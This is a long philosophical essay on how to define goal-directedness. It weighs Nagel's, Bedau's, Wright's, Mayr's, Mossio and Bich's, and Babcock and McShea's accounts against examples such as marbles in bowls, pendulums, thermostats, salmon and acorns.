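On the most straightforward reading, at least two independent variables must govern the system's behaviour. Bedau accepts that this excludes a marble in a bowl and a simple pendulum, which he treats as governed by gravity alone. But if a pendulum's bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the air temperature, two independent variables govern the pendulum, since we can't work out the temperature from the strength of gravity. The same is true if the pendulum hangs from a balloon that rises and falls with atmospheric pressure, because gravity is slightly weaker at higher altitudes (about 0.3 per cent weaker at ten kilometres than at sea level). Both pendulums meet the condition, yet it would be strange if a rubber band or a change of altitude gave a pendulum a goal.

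Real systems also provide such examples. The length, mass and air resistance of a pendulum all vary a little for reasons unrelated to gravity. Someone could float the marble's bowl on a pond, or make the marble out of something that melts. As Bedau says, the condition excludes only idealised systems, of which the world contains very few.

Bedau could even have said that Nagel's independence requirement excludes nothing. A pendulum bob can pass through any point of its swing at any speed, depending on how hard someone pushed it, so its position and speed are independent in Nagel's sense. Nagel might answer that he meant variables belonging to different parts of a system, but a rubber band and a bob are different parts. Bedau decisively refutes this reading.

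Temperature and altitude don't help bring the bob back, so a defender could require at least two independent *restoring* forces. In Nagel's simplified account of water balance, the kidneys and the muscles both restore the proportion of water in the blood, while gravity alone restores the rubber and balloon pendulums. Bedau replies with a pendulum that has a steel bob and a magnet under the lowest point of its swing. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back, but adding a magnet to a pendulum doesn't give it a goal.

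It is unclear how strictly to read "independent". In the assembled magnetic pendulum, the position of the bob determines both the pull of gravity back towards the bottom and the pull of the magnet. The two pulls can't take just any combination of values, so they are not independent by Nagel's own criterion. But that criterion also excludes the standard example, the kidneys and muscles, because in Nagel's account the proportion of water in the blood determines what both of them do. Reading "independent" loosely enough to include them would also admit the magnetic pendulum.

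The requirement also excludes the Watt governor, which Bedau doesn't mention. The governor can restore the engine's speed only by changing the flow of steam. Nagel used the governor to introduce the condition, so the condition can't require two restoring forces, whatever we think of magnets.

### Do the kidneys work together with anything?

Bedau next considers whether the restoring variables of a goal-directed system must be coordinated as well as independent. He agrees that this requirement would exclude the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and magnetism happen to pull the same way but don't work together. He thinks it would also exclude the system that regulates water in the blood, because the kidneys and muscles each respond directly to the concentration of water and not to one another.

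This argument depends on a simplified picture of the body. As we saw, muscles don't top up the blood in the way Nagel supposed, and the body makes up a shortage mainly through thirst. Thirst and the kidneys are coordinated. A rise in the blood's concentration triggers both thirst and the release of vasopressin, the hormone that makes the kidneys save water. Drinking also affects the hormone directly, since a thirsty animal's vasopressin level begins to fall within minutes of its first gulps, before most of the water has reached its blood. One part of the system therefore adjusts to another, whereas gravity and a magnet never adjust to each other.

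Bedau's counterexample fails once we correct the physiology, but the condition still excludes the Watt governor, because it requires at least two restoring variables and the governor has only one. Coordination may be common in complicated organisms, but a system doesn't need it to have a goal, at least if we accept the examples Nagel started from.

### Corrections that depend on the disturbance

Nagel may instead have wanted the *deflecting* variables, which push a system away from its end state, to be independent of the *restoring* ones. This would explain what he says about the marble. Suppose a steady breeze pushes the marble up the side of the bowl. It stops where the pull of the slope equals the push of the breeze, so the strength of the push determines the strength of the pull. The rubber, balloon and magnetic pendulums fail the condition for the same reason.

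Bedau's strongest refutation is that the independence condition also excludes everything that corrects itself successfully. Ann stays in balance on a hot day because her kidneys produce less urine when she loses more water in other ways. Beth's kidneys meet the condition because their output never changes, but for the same reason they do nothing to keep her in balance. Compensating for a disturbance means responding in a way that depends on it, so nothing can both have persistence and meet the condition. This argument doesn't need the example of a pendulum. Andrew Woodfield had raised the same problem for Nagel, and Bedau calls it well known.

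### Shattering the bowl

Nagel answered Woodfield in 1977 by adding an exception. The deflecting and restoring variables must be independent *apart from* the balance between them that the system brings about. This balance must result from how the system is put together, and laws of nature alone must not guarantee it. In a steam engine, for example, the balance results from the connection between the engine and its governor. Nagel said that if a law of nature had linked the engine's speed to the governor, we could no longer call the engine goal-directed.

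In Bedau's wording of the condition, the system brings about the balance because of the variables' role in goal-directed processes. We should leave out the reason, since a definition of goal-directedness can't rely on our already knowing which processes are goal-directed. We could then test the condition by dismantling the system and seeing whether the two variables become independent.

Bedau applies Nagel's test to the marble by shattering the bowl or slicing off its sides. The marble no longer returns when pushed, so the correction no longer balances the disturbance. The balance therefore depended on the bowl's structure as well as on the law of gravity. By Nagel's test, a marble in an unbroken bowl is goal-directed.

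Bedau is right that the laws of motion do not bring a marble to the bottom of a bowl unless there is a bowl. If Nagel thought that laws alone explained the marble's return, he was mistaken. But shattering the bowl is less like disconnecting a governor than like throwing it away. When someone disconnects a governor, the engine still has a speed and the arms still have a spread, so we can check that any speed can occur with any spread. When someone shatters the bowl and leaves the marble on a flat table, the restoring force is zero however hard anyone pushes the marble. Because that force no longer varies, we can't check whether any push can occur with any restoring force.

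Nagel could therefore tighten his condition to require that, when someone breaks the connection between the two variables, both still exist and each can vary without the other. The governor meets this condition and the marble in the bowl does not, so the shattered bowl is not a counterexample to the tighter version.

A small trolley on a level track, joined to a post by a spring, passes the tighter test just as the governor does. If someone pushes the trolley, the spring stretches or shortens, and after a few swings friction brings the trolley to rest where it began. Its behaviour has the plasticity and persistence of a damped pendulum. If someone unhooks the spring, the trolley can stand anywhere on the track, and the spring can be stretched by any amount, wherever the trolley is. Both variables still exist and each varies without the other, so they depended on each other only because someone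 had hooked the trolley and spring together. Yet anyone who denies that a marble in a bowl has a goal will surely say the same of the trolley.

So Bedau's conclusion about Nagel's last version stands, although his own example does not establish it. Tugby finds it hard to think of a negative-feedback system whose controlling variables are not independent of each other under the laws of nature. There may well be none, which would make independence necessary for negative feedback, but the trolley example shows that it isn't sufficient.

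The governor and the trolley also differ in a way that Nagel's condition doesn't mention. An engineer can disconnect the governor's arms from the steam valve and leave the spindle turning, so that the engine still moves the arms but the arms no longer affect the engine. The trolley's effect on the spring can't be separated from the spring's effect on the trolley, because when the trolley stretches the spring, the spring pulls back with equal force through the same connection.

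### More and more complicated pendulums

The last condition Bedau considers, which comes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, replaces independence with the requirement that the causal connection between the disturbance and the correction not be simple and direct. This excludes the marble, because pushing it up the side of the bowl immediately changes the force on it, but includes a guided missile or a woodpecker searching for grubs.

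Bedau replies by describing a complicated pendulum. A steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet. This pendulum hangs from the bob of another one, and the whole apparatus is in a chamber without gravity. A generator at a distant waterfall powers the magnet. The length of the rubber band depends on the chamber's temperature, which depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causes of the device's motion are complex and remote, but it has no more of a goal than a simple pendulum.

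Bedau's example is not very convincing, because most of its complications are in the wrong place. The condition concerns the path from the disturbance to the correction. Traffic on the bridge changes the length of the rubber band, but a push on the bob doesn't change the traffic. The waterfall determines the magnet's strength, but when someone pushes the bob aside, the magnet pulls it back as directly as it would if it ran on a battery. To complicate the path itself, Bedau would have to add something like a camera that detects where the bob is and a circuit that switches on whichever magnet would bring it back. That device would be similar to a thermostat, though more elaborate, and it is no longer obvious that it has no goal.

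The same doubt applies to Bedau's general method. He argues that because one more rubber band or magnet doesn't give a pendulum a goal, no amount of added machinery would. But the additions he considers don't include those that a defender of the system-property view would expect to matter.

Van Gulick's condition fails for a simpler reason. In a toilet cistern, a float sinks as the water level falls and opens a valve, which lets in water until the float has risen far enough to close it. The connection is simple and direct, but the cistern keeps its water at a set level in much the same way as a governor keeps an engine at a set speed. If the governor is goal-directed, the cistern seems to be too. A condition about complexity would exclude the cistern but include a needlessly roundabout version of the same mechanism.

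Okasha also concludes that no version of the system-property view has excluded the marble while meeting the other demands on a definition of goal-directedness. Bedau goes further and claims that no condition on a system's causes could do so. He thinks the marble has no goal because it doesn't benefit from reaching the bottom. His six cases show that neither a count of independent variables nor a measure of complexity separates an engine with a governor from a trolley on a spring, but they don't show that every condition on causes must fail.

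## What has been proposed to separate goals from mere equilibria?

Some philosophers and biologists try to distinguish the engine with a governor from the trolley on a spring by considering more than how a system returns after a disturbance. They ask why the behaviour occurs, what controls it, what it is good for, or what it keeps in existence. Others accept that the trolley also has a goal, if only to a small degree.

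### Behaviour that occurs because of its result

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the philosopher Charles Taylor proposed that behaviour is directed at an end when it occurs because it is required for that end. "Required" is too strong when several means would do. Larry Wright's *Teleological Explanations* (1976) has a weaker version, on which a system does *B* for the sake of *G* if and only if:

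- *B* tends to bring about *G*; and
- *B* occurs *because* it tends to bring about *G*.

A marble in a bowl meets the first condition, because rolling downhill tends to bring it to the bottom. We can test the second by pressing a dent into the side of the bowl. A marble that reaches the dent rolls in and stays there, even though rolling downhill no longer takes it to the bottom. The marble fails the second condition, because it rolls downhill whether or not this tends to take it to the bottom.

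Unfortunately, a thermostat fails a similar test. If it is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it switches on the cooling when the room is cold and leaves it on as the room gets colder. Shivering would probably fail too. If a drug kept the muscles from releasing heat, a cold person's brain would presumably go on sending the signals that cause shivering.

A defender of Wright can look further back for the explanation. People shiver in the cold because shivering warmed their ancestors and helped them survive, and thermostats control heaters because somebody wanted warm rooms. Nothing similar explains why marbles roll downhill. This separates the first two cases from the third, as expected, but it makes goals depend on history. Suppose a cloud of molecules came together by accident as an exact copy of a living person. The copy would shiver and sweat as we do, but on this account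 its shivering would have no goal, because it would have no ancestors. Anyone who thinks goal-directedness consists in how a system is organised now will find this hard to accept.

The "because" in Wright's second condition can sometimes refer to the present rather than to an organism's ancestry. When Jennings irritated *Stentor*, a single-celled animal, with fine particles, it bent away, and if bending didn't get rid of them, it usually did something else. What it does next depends on whether its last response worked. A thermostat stops heating when the heating has worked, but it does nothing different when the heating fails. On this reading, a thermostat has no goal, and neither does shivering by itself. A person who shivers, then walks about and finally lights a fire would still have one.

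Wright's conditions also seem to admit a stick in a stream. The current presses the stick against a rock, and the eddy that forms around the stick holds it there. The stick stays in that position because the position produces the eddy, but it doesn't stay there in order to produce one. Requiring persistence as well would exclude the stick, which floats away if someone knocks it loose, but a candle flame is harder to exclude. The flame melts the wax that feeds it, keeps melting wax because melted wax keeps it alight, and straightens up again if a draught bends it.

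### A program that evolved

Mayr requires that a program guide the process. This excludes the flame, because no program for it existed before someone lit it. He also applied the word "program" to clocks and loaded dice, which caused trouble, so we consider only evolved programs here. The marble has no such program, but temperature regulation does if the genes that help build the brain's control centre count as one.

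Nagel's counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex, which has a program but no persistence. Mayr could have defended the reflex as goal-directed, since the kick looks aimless mainly because a doctor triggers it in someone who is sitting down. The doctor's hammer briefly stretches the thigh muscle, and the reflex contracts it. When a standing person's knee starts to buckle, the same muscle stretches, and the same reflex helps to straighten the leg.

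The greylag goose is a better example of Nagel's point. When a goose sees an egg outside her nest, she reaches over it with her bill and pulls the egg back, moving her bill from side to side to keep it from rolling away. In the 1930s Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen found that if the egg disappeared halfway, the side-to-side movements stopped but the goose kept drawing her bill back to the nest. If evolved programs control both movements, having such a program can't explain why only the side-to-side movement responds to where the egg is.

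Mayr could require persistence as well as a program, which would exclude the goose's empty pull along with the marble. But it is doubtful that organisms contain programs of the kind he had in mind. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) agree with the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela that it is arbitrary to credit the genome alone with what the whole organism does.

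Fruit fly development shows the difficulty. The mother deposits RNA at one end of the egg, and the egg makes a protein from it that spreads out, becoming less concentrated toward the other end. A head develops where the concentration is high. The nuclei along the egg all contain the same DNA, so the DNA alone can't determine which end becomes the head.

A defender can say that the program contains conditional instructions, such as "build a head if there is a lot of this protein". That is a reasonable description, and development could hardly work otherwise, because a list of fixed steps would fail at the first accident, as when the goose keeps pulling after the egg is gone. But conditional instructions help because they fit the response to the circumstances, and Sommerhoff and Nagel had already described that fit without mentioning programs.

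The condition also has trouble accounting for goals at the beginning of life. Mossio and Bich point out that natural selection requires organisms that can already survive and reproduce. If those activities are goal-directed, as they usually seem to be, then some goals must have existed before the evolved programs that Mayr thought goals depend on.

### An end that does some good

Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because nothing is better off when it reaches the bottom. A mammal benefits from a steady temperature, a woodpecker from finding grubs, and the people who run a steam engine from its governor. He suggests that a system's tendency to keep an equilibrium is goal-directed only if it is of value to something. He means this as a necessary condition, not a full definition. In a note, he adds that it may be enough for someone to believe or intend that the system is of value.

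Value in this sense is not the same as people's interest in the outcome. If a system had a goal only when someone took an interest in its end state, nothing could have had goals before people existed, and species that nobody ever discovers would have none. Bedau also notes that we could care a lot about whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl, and this would not give the marble a goal.

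To test his idea, Bedau imagines a creature whose balance organ is a marble in a bowl. The creature keeps its balance, which is good for it, if the marble stays at the bottom. He also imagines people who use a marble in a bowl to measure how stable a surface is. In both cases the marble moves exactly as an ordinary marble in a bowl would, but it now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Bedau concludes that at least part of what the ordinary marble lacks is a suitable connection with something's good.

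However, Bedau has changed more than the value. An ordinary marble's position affects little besides the marble, while the position of the marble in the organ presumably affects the creature's muscles, which correct its posture. Perhaps this larger process of correction has the goal. Bedau anticipates the objection and replies that a simple equilibrium system can also be part of a complicated solar system in which nothing has a goal. This shows that being part of a larger system isn't enough for a goal, but not that a system that corrects its posture needs a benefit as well.

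To find out, we would have to keep the muscles and remove the benefit. An experiment on shrimps came close to this. Like many animals, shrimps have an organ similar to the one Bedau imagined. It is a small pit lined with sensory hairs, where grains of sand press on the lowest hairs. Shrimps lose the sand when they moult and then replace it. In 1893 the physiologist Alois Kreidl gave them iron filings to use instead, and when he held a magnet above them, they turned upside down. This did the shrimps no good, but they still seem to have been aiming at something.

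Bedau could answer that the organ is good for a shrimp under normal conditions, a phrase he uses about his imaginary creature. The goal would then depend on what usually benefits the animal rather than on what benefits it now. To apply this criterion, we would have to decide which conditions are normal and how long a behaviour can do no good before it no longer has a goal.

The more familiar worry is that values are not part of nature. Bedau quotes the environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott, who held that observers project value onto natural objects through their feelings. Bedau has three replies. First, he claims only that goals and values go together, so someone who thinks values are projections can think the same of goals. Second, the value isn't moral, since water is good for a plant without being just or right for it. Third, philosophers no longer agree that facts and values are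 sharply distinct.

The appeal to non-moral value is the most useful of these proposals, because a botanist can find out whether water helps a plant to flourish. But if Bedau is right that goals involve values, and Callicott is right that value depends on someone's feelings, a salmon's goal would depend on somebody's feelings about salmon. This is a problem for anyone who wants to define goals without referring to minds.

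Bedau holds that something can be good only for a thing with interests of its own, independent of anyone else's. A plant has such interests even though it has no desires. The vortex in a draining bath also needs water to keep going, but he denies that the water is good for the vortex, because a vortex can't be better or worse off. He admits that explaining this difference would require a theory of value.

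Without such a theory, Bedau's condition may be circular. He explains a thing's ends by what is good for it, but many philosophers have explained what is good for a thing by its natural end. Bedau replies that concepts can shed light on one another even if we have to define them together. That may be true, but it doesn't help with unfamiliar cases. If we don't know whether a flame has goals, we can't find out from its interests if we have to work out its interests from its goals.

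### Systems that maintain themselves

A marble can continue to exist without doing anything, but a plant has to keep taking in water and light and rebuilding its parts. This difference might explain why a plant has interests, and therefore goals, without presupposing either. Mossio and Bich identify an organism's goal with its conditions of existence, which its activity helps to maintain.

Mossio and Bich's account relies on the idea of a constraint. A constraint channels a process and stays much the same while the process runs, as an enzyme does when it speeds up a reaction. A slope likewise constrains a ball that rolls down it, but the ball does nothing to produce the slope. In an organism, constraints maintain one another. The heart pumps blood through the vessels, which direct some of it to the heart muscle and the walls of the larger vessels. These tissues would die without it. Mossio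 and Bich call this mutual dependence closure.

The marble fails this condition because it does nothing to maintain its bowl. Temperature regulation meets it because warmth keeps the muscles and nerves working, and they help keep the body warm.

The water cycle is a harder case. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and water from the sea forms clouds that bring more rain. The philosopher Georg Toepfer counts such cycles as teleological. Mossio and Bich disagree, because the slope of the land determines where a river runs, and the water cycle doesn't produce the land. Rivers do carve their beds, but the water cycle would continue if they didn't, whereas the blood would stop circulating if the body stopped maintaining the heart. Mossio and Bich regard it as unsettled whether simpler systems that sustain themselves, such as convection cells, constrain themselves in the relevant sense.

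In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) distinguish two ways a process can end. A terminal process continues until external conditions allow no further change in the same direction. Frozen food, for example, thaws until it is as warm as the kitchen, and a marble rolls until it can get no lower. A target-directed process ends at a value that depends on conditions inside the system, and reaching that value requires work that changes what would otherwise happen. Putting on a coat to slow the loss of body heat is an example. The work can also speed up a change that would happen anyway, as when someone stirs tea to dissolve the sugar faster.

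Being far from equilibrium isn't enough to make a process target-directed. Convection cells in heated oil are well organised, but they speed up the flow of heat that evens out the temperature difference they depend on. Deacon and García-Valdecasas therefore ask how self-organising processes could keep one another from running down. They describe a hypothetical molecular system, the autogen, which works as follows:

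1. Two catalysts each speed up the formation of the other from raw materials around them. On their own, they would eventually use up the materials or drift apart.
2. These reactions also produce molecules that fit together into a closed shell, like the shell of a virus. On its own, a growing shell would use up the shell molecules near it and might never close.
3. Shells grow best where the catalysts are most active, so they tend to enclose some of them. This cuts the catalysts off from raw materials, which stops the reactions, but it also keeps the catalysts together.
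4. If the shell breaks open where there are raw materials, the reactions start again and a new shell forms. Sometimes more than one may form, in which case the autogen has reproduced.

The autogen's target state is a closed shell with the catalysts inside. Each process supplies conditions that the other needs, and together they restore the shell after damage. Oddly, nothing happens once the autogen has reached this goal. In that respect, a sealed autogen is more like a marble at rest than a body that has to keep burning food to stay at 37 °C. Deacon and García-Valdecasas could reply that an autogen makes the parts that bring it back to this state, whereas a marble depends on a bowl it didn't make.

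López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, define goal-directedness as "viability-biased maintenance", meaning that a system has goals if it is organised to favour states that support its own continued existence. They exclude systems that merely relax to equilibrium and systems whose goals come from outside. To test whether a system maintains its own constraints, they suggest disabling one and seeing whether the system restores it, replaces it or works around it. A cut in the skin heals, for example, but a thermostat does not replace a broken switch. They warn that no single test is enough, partly because damage can have many unintended effects.

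### Thermostats and harmful behaviour

On these accounts, any goal a thermostat has comes from its designer or user. Mossio and Bich therefore call artefacts teleological only in an extrinsic sense. They complain that cybernetics hides the difference between artefacts and organisms by defining a regulator's goal as the range within which it keeps some variable, whether a designer chose that range or an organism's survival depends on it. Deacon and García-Valdecasas accept that a thermostat's behaviour is directed towards its set point, but note that someone designed it to be.

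The difference is real, but it may concern where a goal comes from rather than whether there is one. Suppose a thermostat in an Arctic hut would crack if its temperature fell below −40 °C. By keeping the hut warm, it helps preserve itself. An identical thermostat in a Lisbon flat never faces this danger, yet it would be strange if only the Arctic one were directed at a temperature. Mossio and Bich could say that neither thermostat achieves closure, since neither produces its own parts. Still, adding some self-maintenance to a thermostat seems to make the room's temperature matter to its survival without changing how it is directed at that temperature.

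Behaviour that harms an organism is also difficult for these accounts, because it can be as persistent as behaviour that helps. They can explain some of it as the result of a useful process operating in unusual conditions. The shrimps' balance organ normally helps keep them alive, so turning over under a magnet is a mistake in pursuing survival. The same might be true of a body that defends an unhealthy weight, if the process responsible once protected people from famine.

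Other behaviour that harms an organism may help maintain a larger system. Mossio and Bich allow in principle that closure can occur in systems larger than an organism, such as symbioses and ecosystems. If a honeybee colony also qualifies, a bee that dies after stinging an intruder helps maintain the colony rather than itself.

Hairworms grow inside crickets, but the adult worm has to get into water to reproduce. When an infected cricket comes across water, it tends to jump in and may drown. Biologists who pulled such crickets out of a swimming pool reported that they went straight back. This behaviour does nothing to maintain the cricket, so an account based on self-maintenance has to attribute the goal to the worm. That is plausible, and self-maintenance does help us decide whose goal it is, but we can establish that the behaviour is directed at water before we know about the worm.

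The four conditions agree about the marble, and they can all include temperature regulation. They disagree about the cases in between.

| Condition | Thermostat | Candle flame | Body defending an unhealthy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour occurs because of its result | Yes, if we count the designer's reasons | Apparently yes | Yes, if selection favoured it |
| An evolved program guides it | No | No | Yes |
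| The end is good for something | Yes, for its users | Only if someone uses the candle | Not now |
| The system maintains itself | Not by producing its own parts | Disputed | Yes, but this behaviour may not help |

### Adding no condition

One response to these disagreements is to stop looking for a further condition. The philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea defend field theory, which treats goal-directedness as a common feature of the physical world. In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (2023), they describe a goal-directed thing as a small entity inside a larger physical field that guides it. They use "field" to mean any physical structure that extends over an area and affects the things within it, such as a magnetic field, the smell of food, or even an advertising campaign.

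Their main example is a bacterium that swims towards food. Nutrients spreading through water form a gradient, with the highest concentration near the source. The bacterium can't steer straight for the source, so it swims in one direction for a while, tumbles, and sets off in a new direction at random. If the concentration of food rises as it swims, it swims longer before tumbling.

Simple figures show why this is enough. Suppose a bacterium can swim only towards the food or away from it, is equally likely to head in either direction on each run, and moves at 20 micrometres a second. If it swims for 1.5 seconds when it is getting closer and 1 second when it is getting further away, it gains 30 micrometres and loses 20. On average it gets 10 micrometres closer for every 2.5 seconds of swimming, although it never chooses a direction.

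The bacterium can swim up the gradient from anywhere in it, which gives its behaviour plasticity. If a grain of sand knocks it off course, it is still in the gradient and can swim back up, which gives its behaviour persistence. Babcock and McShea conclude that the field guides the bacterium. Nothing inside the bacterium contains information about where the food is, and without the gradient it would wander aimlessly. This also fits the earlier answer to the problem of backward causation, because the gradient exists while the bacterium is swimming.

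But the gradient doesn't determine whether the bacterium swims up it. A species without the right receptors would ignore it, and one harmed by the substance might swim away. The bacterium's constitution makes food its goal, although the field provides the information about where the food is. Babcock and McShea call the internal mechanisms crucial, but their claim that guidance is always external covers only part of what we want to explain.

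Temperature regulation raises the same problem, since cold weather doesn't guide a body to 37 °C. Babcock and McShea can point to fields inside the body, because "external" for them means external to the part that the field guides. Thyroid hormones, for example, circulate throughout the body, affect the heart, liver and muscles, and influence how much heat the body produces. Even so, the set point depends on how the brain responds to such conditions.

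Deacon and García-Valdecasas accept that influences from outside a component direct it, but they argue that an organism's components can produce those influences for one another, which lets the organism as a whole resist its surroundings. This seems to me as much a refinement of field theory as an objection to it, because Babcock and McShea also think that some organisms act independently of outside fields through internal ones.

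On field theory, a marble in a bowl is goal-directed to a low degree, with gravity as the field that guides it. When one billiard ball knocks another across a table, the motion isn't goal-directed, because no field larger than the balls guides the collision. Babcock and McShea claim that goal-directed systems have a common structure, and they regard plasticity and persistence as typical signs of goal-directedness rather than its definition. They can therefore accept a marble that has this structure as a simple case of goal-directedness, so it doesn't refute their theory.

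The theory also implies that some evolutionary trends are goal-directed, although nobody intends them. White-throated rails from Madagascar colonised the atoll of Aldabra and lost the ability to fly, probably because there were few predators. The sea later covered the atoll, and the flightless birds died out. After the atoll re-emerged, more rails arrived from Madagascar, and their descendants also became flightless. According to field theory, the island's ecology is a field that guided both populations to the same result.

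Defenders of field theory can accept the objection that this merely redescribes natural selection, since they want to show that selection has the same structure as a bacterium's search for food. But they don't count every evolutionary trend as goal-directed. If the first members of a group have hardly any limbs, the average number may rise simply because no animal can have fewer than zero. That trend has no goal, because the limit comes from arithmetic rather than a physical field. The theory also doesn't imply that evolution was bound to produce flightless rails or humans.

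If goal-directedness comes in degrees, the concept can distinguish a salmon from a marble by how much of it each has, even if marbles and evolutionary trends have goals. Everything around us has some mass, for example, but it is still useful to say that an elephant has more than a mouse. This is a reply to Nagel's complaint that a term applied this widely no longer distinguishes anything, which would be a good objection if goal-directedness were all or nothing. The reply depends on our being able to compare degrees of goal-directedness, which will be harder than comparing masses if one system can have more plasticity than another but less persistence.

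Bedau also objects that if all equilibrium systems count as goal-directed, a defective system would be directed at the wrong goal. Suppose a brain injury leaves someone's body holding its temperature at 34 °C. Without a further condition, 34 °C is now the goal of their temperature regulation, and the body is reaching it perfectly well. A defender of the definition can accept this and say the fault is that the damaged part no longer performs its function, which is to help keep the body at a temperature where its organs work properly. We could then use the definition of a goal to describe what the injured body is doing, but we would need a theory of function to say what has gone wrong.

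## Can a process be directed at a goal it never reaches?

A body that a brain injury leaves at 34 °C still reaches a state and keeps it, but most acorns never become oaks. Squirrels eat them or they rot. In a wood where the number of oaks stays constant, each tree drops many thousands of acorns in its life, and on average only one grows into an oak that replaces it. If the goal of a process is the end state it reaches, the goal of a typical acorn would seem to be getting eaten or rotting.

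Babcock and McShea note that words such as "aim" and "try" imply that failure is possible. A lion chasing a gazelle is trying to catch it, even though the gazelle usually gets away. According to Tugby, the philosopher Lowell Nissen complained that Braithwaite's account and others like it were theories of "trial and success", which did not allow for behaviour directed at goals it never reaches.

The definition leaves some room for failure, because it requires only that a process *tends* to reach its end state. As with Ann's kidneys, "tends" describes how the process responds to its circumstances. It can't mean "usually", because most acorns never become oaks. An acorn that lands on its side still sends its root downwards, and if a deer bites off the young shoot, a new one often grows from the base. The acorn therefore has some plasticity and persistence with respect to becoming an oak, whether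 or not a squirrel finds it first. It has none with respect to being eaten, since nothing in the acorn compensates if a squirrel fails to eat it.

### Missed targets and missing ones

A salmon that a bear catches at the river mouth could have reached its home stream if the bear had been elsewhere. Okasha mentions a harder case, in which the stream has dried up and the salmon can no longer reach the end state at all. This case is especially awkward for accounts that define goal-directedness by feedback alone. According to Tugby, Nissen and Garson argue that a feedback system corrects itself using signals from its target, and that there are no such signals when the target doesn't exist.

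However, a salmon can respond to something other than the stream. In the 1970s, biologists exposed young coho salmon to one of two artificial chemicals and released them into Lake Michigan. When the fish were ready to spawn, the biologists added each chemical to a different stream, and the salmon mostly swam up the stream containing the chemical they had been exposed to. A returning salmon steers partly by a remembered smell, which it can still remember after the stream is gone.

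People can even search for something that never existed. In the nineteenth century, astronomers looked for Vulcan, a planet they believed was closer to the Sun than Mercury. Their search was plainly directed at finding it.

A machine can also fail to reach a target it can detect. The steering device described earlier, which corrects by *k* times its error, overshoots by more at every step if *k* is above 2. Pointing at the target is then an unstable state, like a pencil balanced on its point. Unlike the acorn and the salmon, which fail because of their circumstances, this device fails in practically all circumstances. Tugby still describes such a machine as goal-directed.

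A strict defender of the definition can reply that the device has no goal, because no process in it is conducive to pointing at the target. That is consistent, but it means that raising *k* from 1.9 to 2.1 would remove the goal, even though the device would still measure the same error and turn against it. It seems better to say that the target is still the device's set point. The definition then has to change so that a goal can be a state the device corrects towards but does not tend to reach.

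### The cat at the mousehole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat fails to catch a mouse, and its crouching also seems to leave open whether it was after a mouse or a bird. Tugby asks the same about his baby son, who must sometimes have cried at night while his parents slept, and who could have been crying for milk, for play or for a cuddle. Tugby stresses that if a goal consists in a pattern of behaviour, and the behaviour is the same whichever goal we suppose, then nothing makes one answer right, so the difficulty isn't only one of finding out.

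Failure and indeterminacy are separate problems. The oversteering device always fails, but it is clear what it is steering towards. The plankton succeed in keeping their light steady and avoiding predators, but it is unclear which of the two is the goal. Scheffler's cat is an example of both problems.

The cat would presumably have pursued a mouse if one had come out, but Scheffler pointed out that it would also have gone after a bowl of cream if one had been within reach. So the cat would have pursued things other than what it was crouching for.

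The definition can rule out cream as the goal of the cat's crouching, because crouching by a hole is not conducive to getting cream. The cat would move if the mouse's scratching came from another hole, but it would stay where it was if the owner moved the cream to another shelf of the larder. Where it crouches depends on where the mice are, just as Ann's urine output depends on how much water she loses in other ways.

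The cat would presumably crouch in the same way for a vole, or for a clockwork toy that scratched, so its behaviour doesn't determine whether its goal is "a mouse" or "a small thing that scratches". But a cat's goal may not be any more exact than the second description.

### What would have happened

In 1976 Andrew Woodfield observed that defenders of the system-property view needed to appeal to what a process *would* do, and Tugby agrees that this is probably their best chance. The simplest version is as follows:

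A process is directed at *G* if and only if, in suitable conditions, it would reach *G* by plastic and persistent means.

This seems to give the right answer about the acorn, which would become an oak in damp soil without squirrels, and about the astronomers, who would have found Vulcan if it had been there. The problem is the word "suitable". Suppose the cat's owner would hold out some salmon, which the cat much prefers, the moment a mouse appeared. Then the cat would not have caught a mouse if one had appeared, even though it was crouching for one.

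Scheffler gave another example, a dog that is shut in a cave and paws at the door. The dog would presumably leave if the door opened. But Tugby imagines that it is freezing outside, so the dog would feel the cold on its nose and decide to stay. Nissen described similar cases with people, such as someone who wants to unlock a door but would give up at the sight of an intimidating lock.

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to define dispositions, such as fragility. An object can have a disposition but lose it as soon as it is tested. In 1994, C. B. Martin described a device that cuts the power to a live wire at the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live, yet no current would flow if a conductor touched it. The example counts against defining a glass as fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. In 1997, David Lewis added the condition that the object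 keeps, for long enough, the internal property that produces the effect.

A similar addition deals with the salmon example: if a mouse had appeared, *and the cat had stayed in the same psychological and physical state*, the cat would have caught the mouse. But critics of Lewis found other counterexamples, and Tugby shows that objections to theories of goals, many of them older, follow the same pattern.

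| What goes wrong | Disposition | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger removes the disposition | A device cuts the power to a live wire as a conductor touches it | The owner offers salmon as the mouse appears, and the cat loses interest in the mouse |
| Something outside blocks the result | Boron rods prevent a chain reaction in a uranium pile above critical mass | Prey cast strange shadows, which keep a bird from killing them |
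| The result occurs without the disposition | A foam dish isn't fragile, but someone who hates the noise it makes would tear it apart if anything struck it | A bird out to kill reliably wounds its prey, as if wounding were its goal |

Douglas Ehring imagined a bird of prey that systematically misses its target and generally only wounds it, so that a theory based on behaviour would seem to make wounding its goal. The case is less damaging than it looks, because a goal has to be a stable end state, and whether wounding is stable depends on what the bird does next. If the bird strikes again, or soon attacks something else because it is still hungry, the process doesn't settle at wounding. An experimenter could also offer the bird an animal that is already wounded. If its goal were to wound, it would have nothing left to do. Under the definition, wounding is the goal only for a bird that always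 wounds its prey and then loses interest, and it is hard to see what would make killing the real goal of such a bird.

Woodfield didn't hold the system-property view himself, but he worked out how Braithwaite could deal with blocked results. Braithwaite could add the proviso that the behaviour would have ended in the goal if there had been no obstacles, counting the absence of something essential as an obstacle. Tugby objects that if we try to list every possible obstacle, the list may never end. But if we define an obstacle as anything that would prevent the outcome, the proviso is trivial, because every process reaches every outcome unless something prevents it. A marble at the bottom of a bowl would then be directed at the ceiling, with its own weight as the obstacle.

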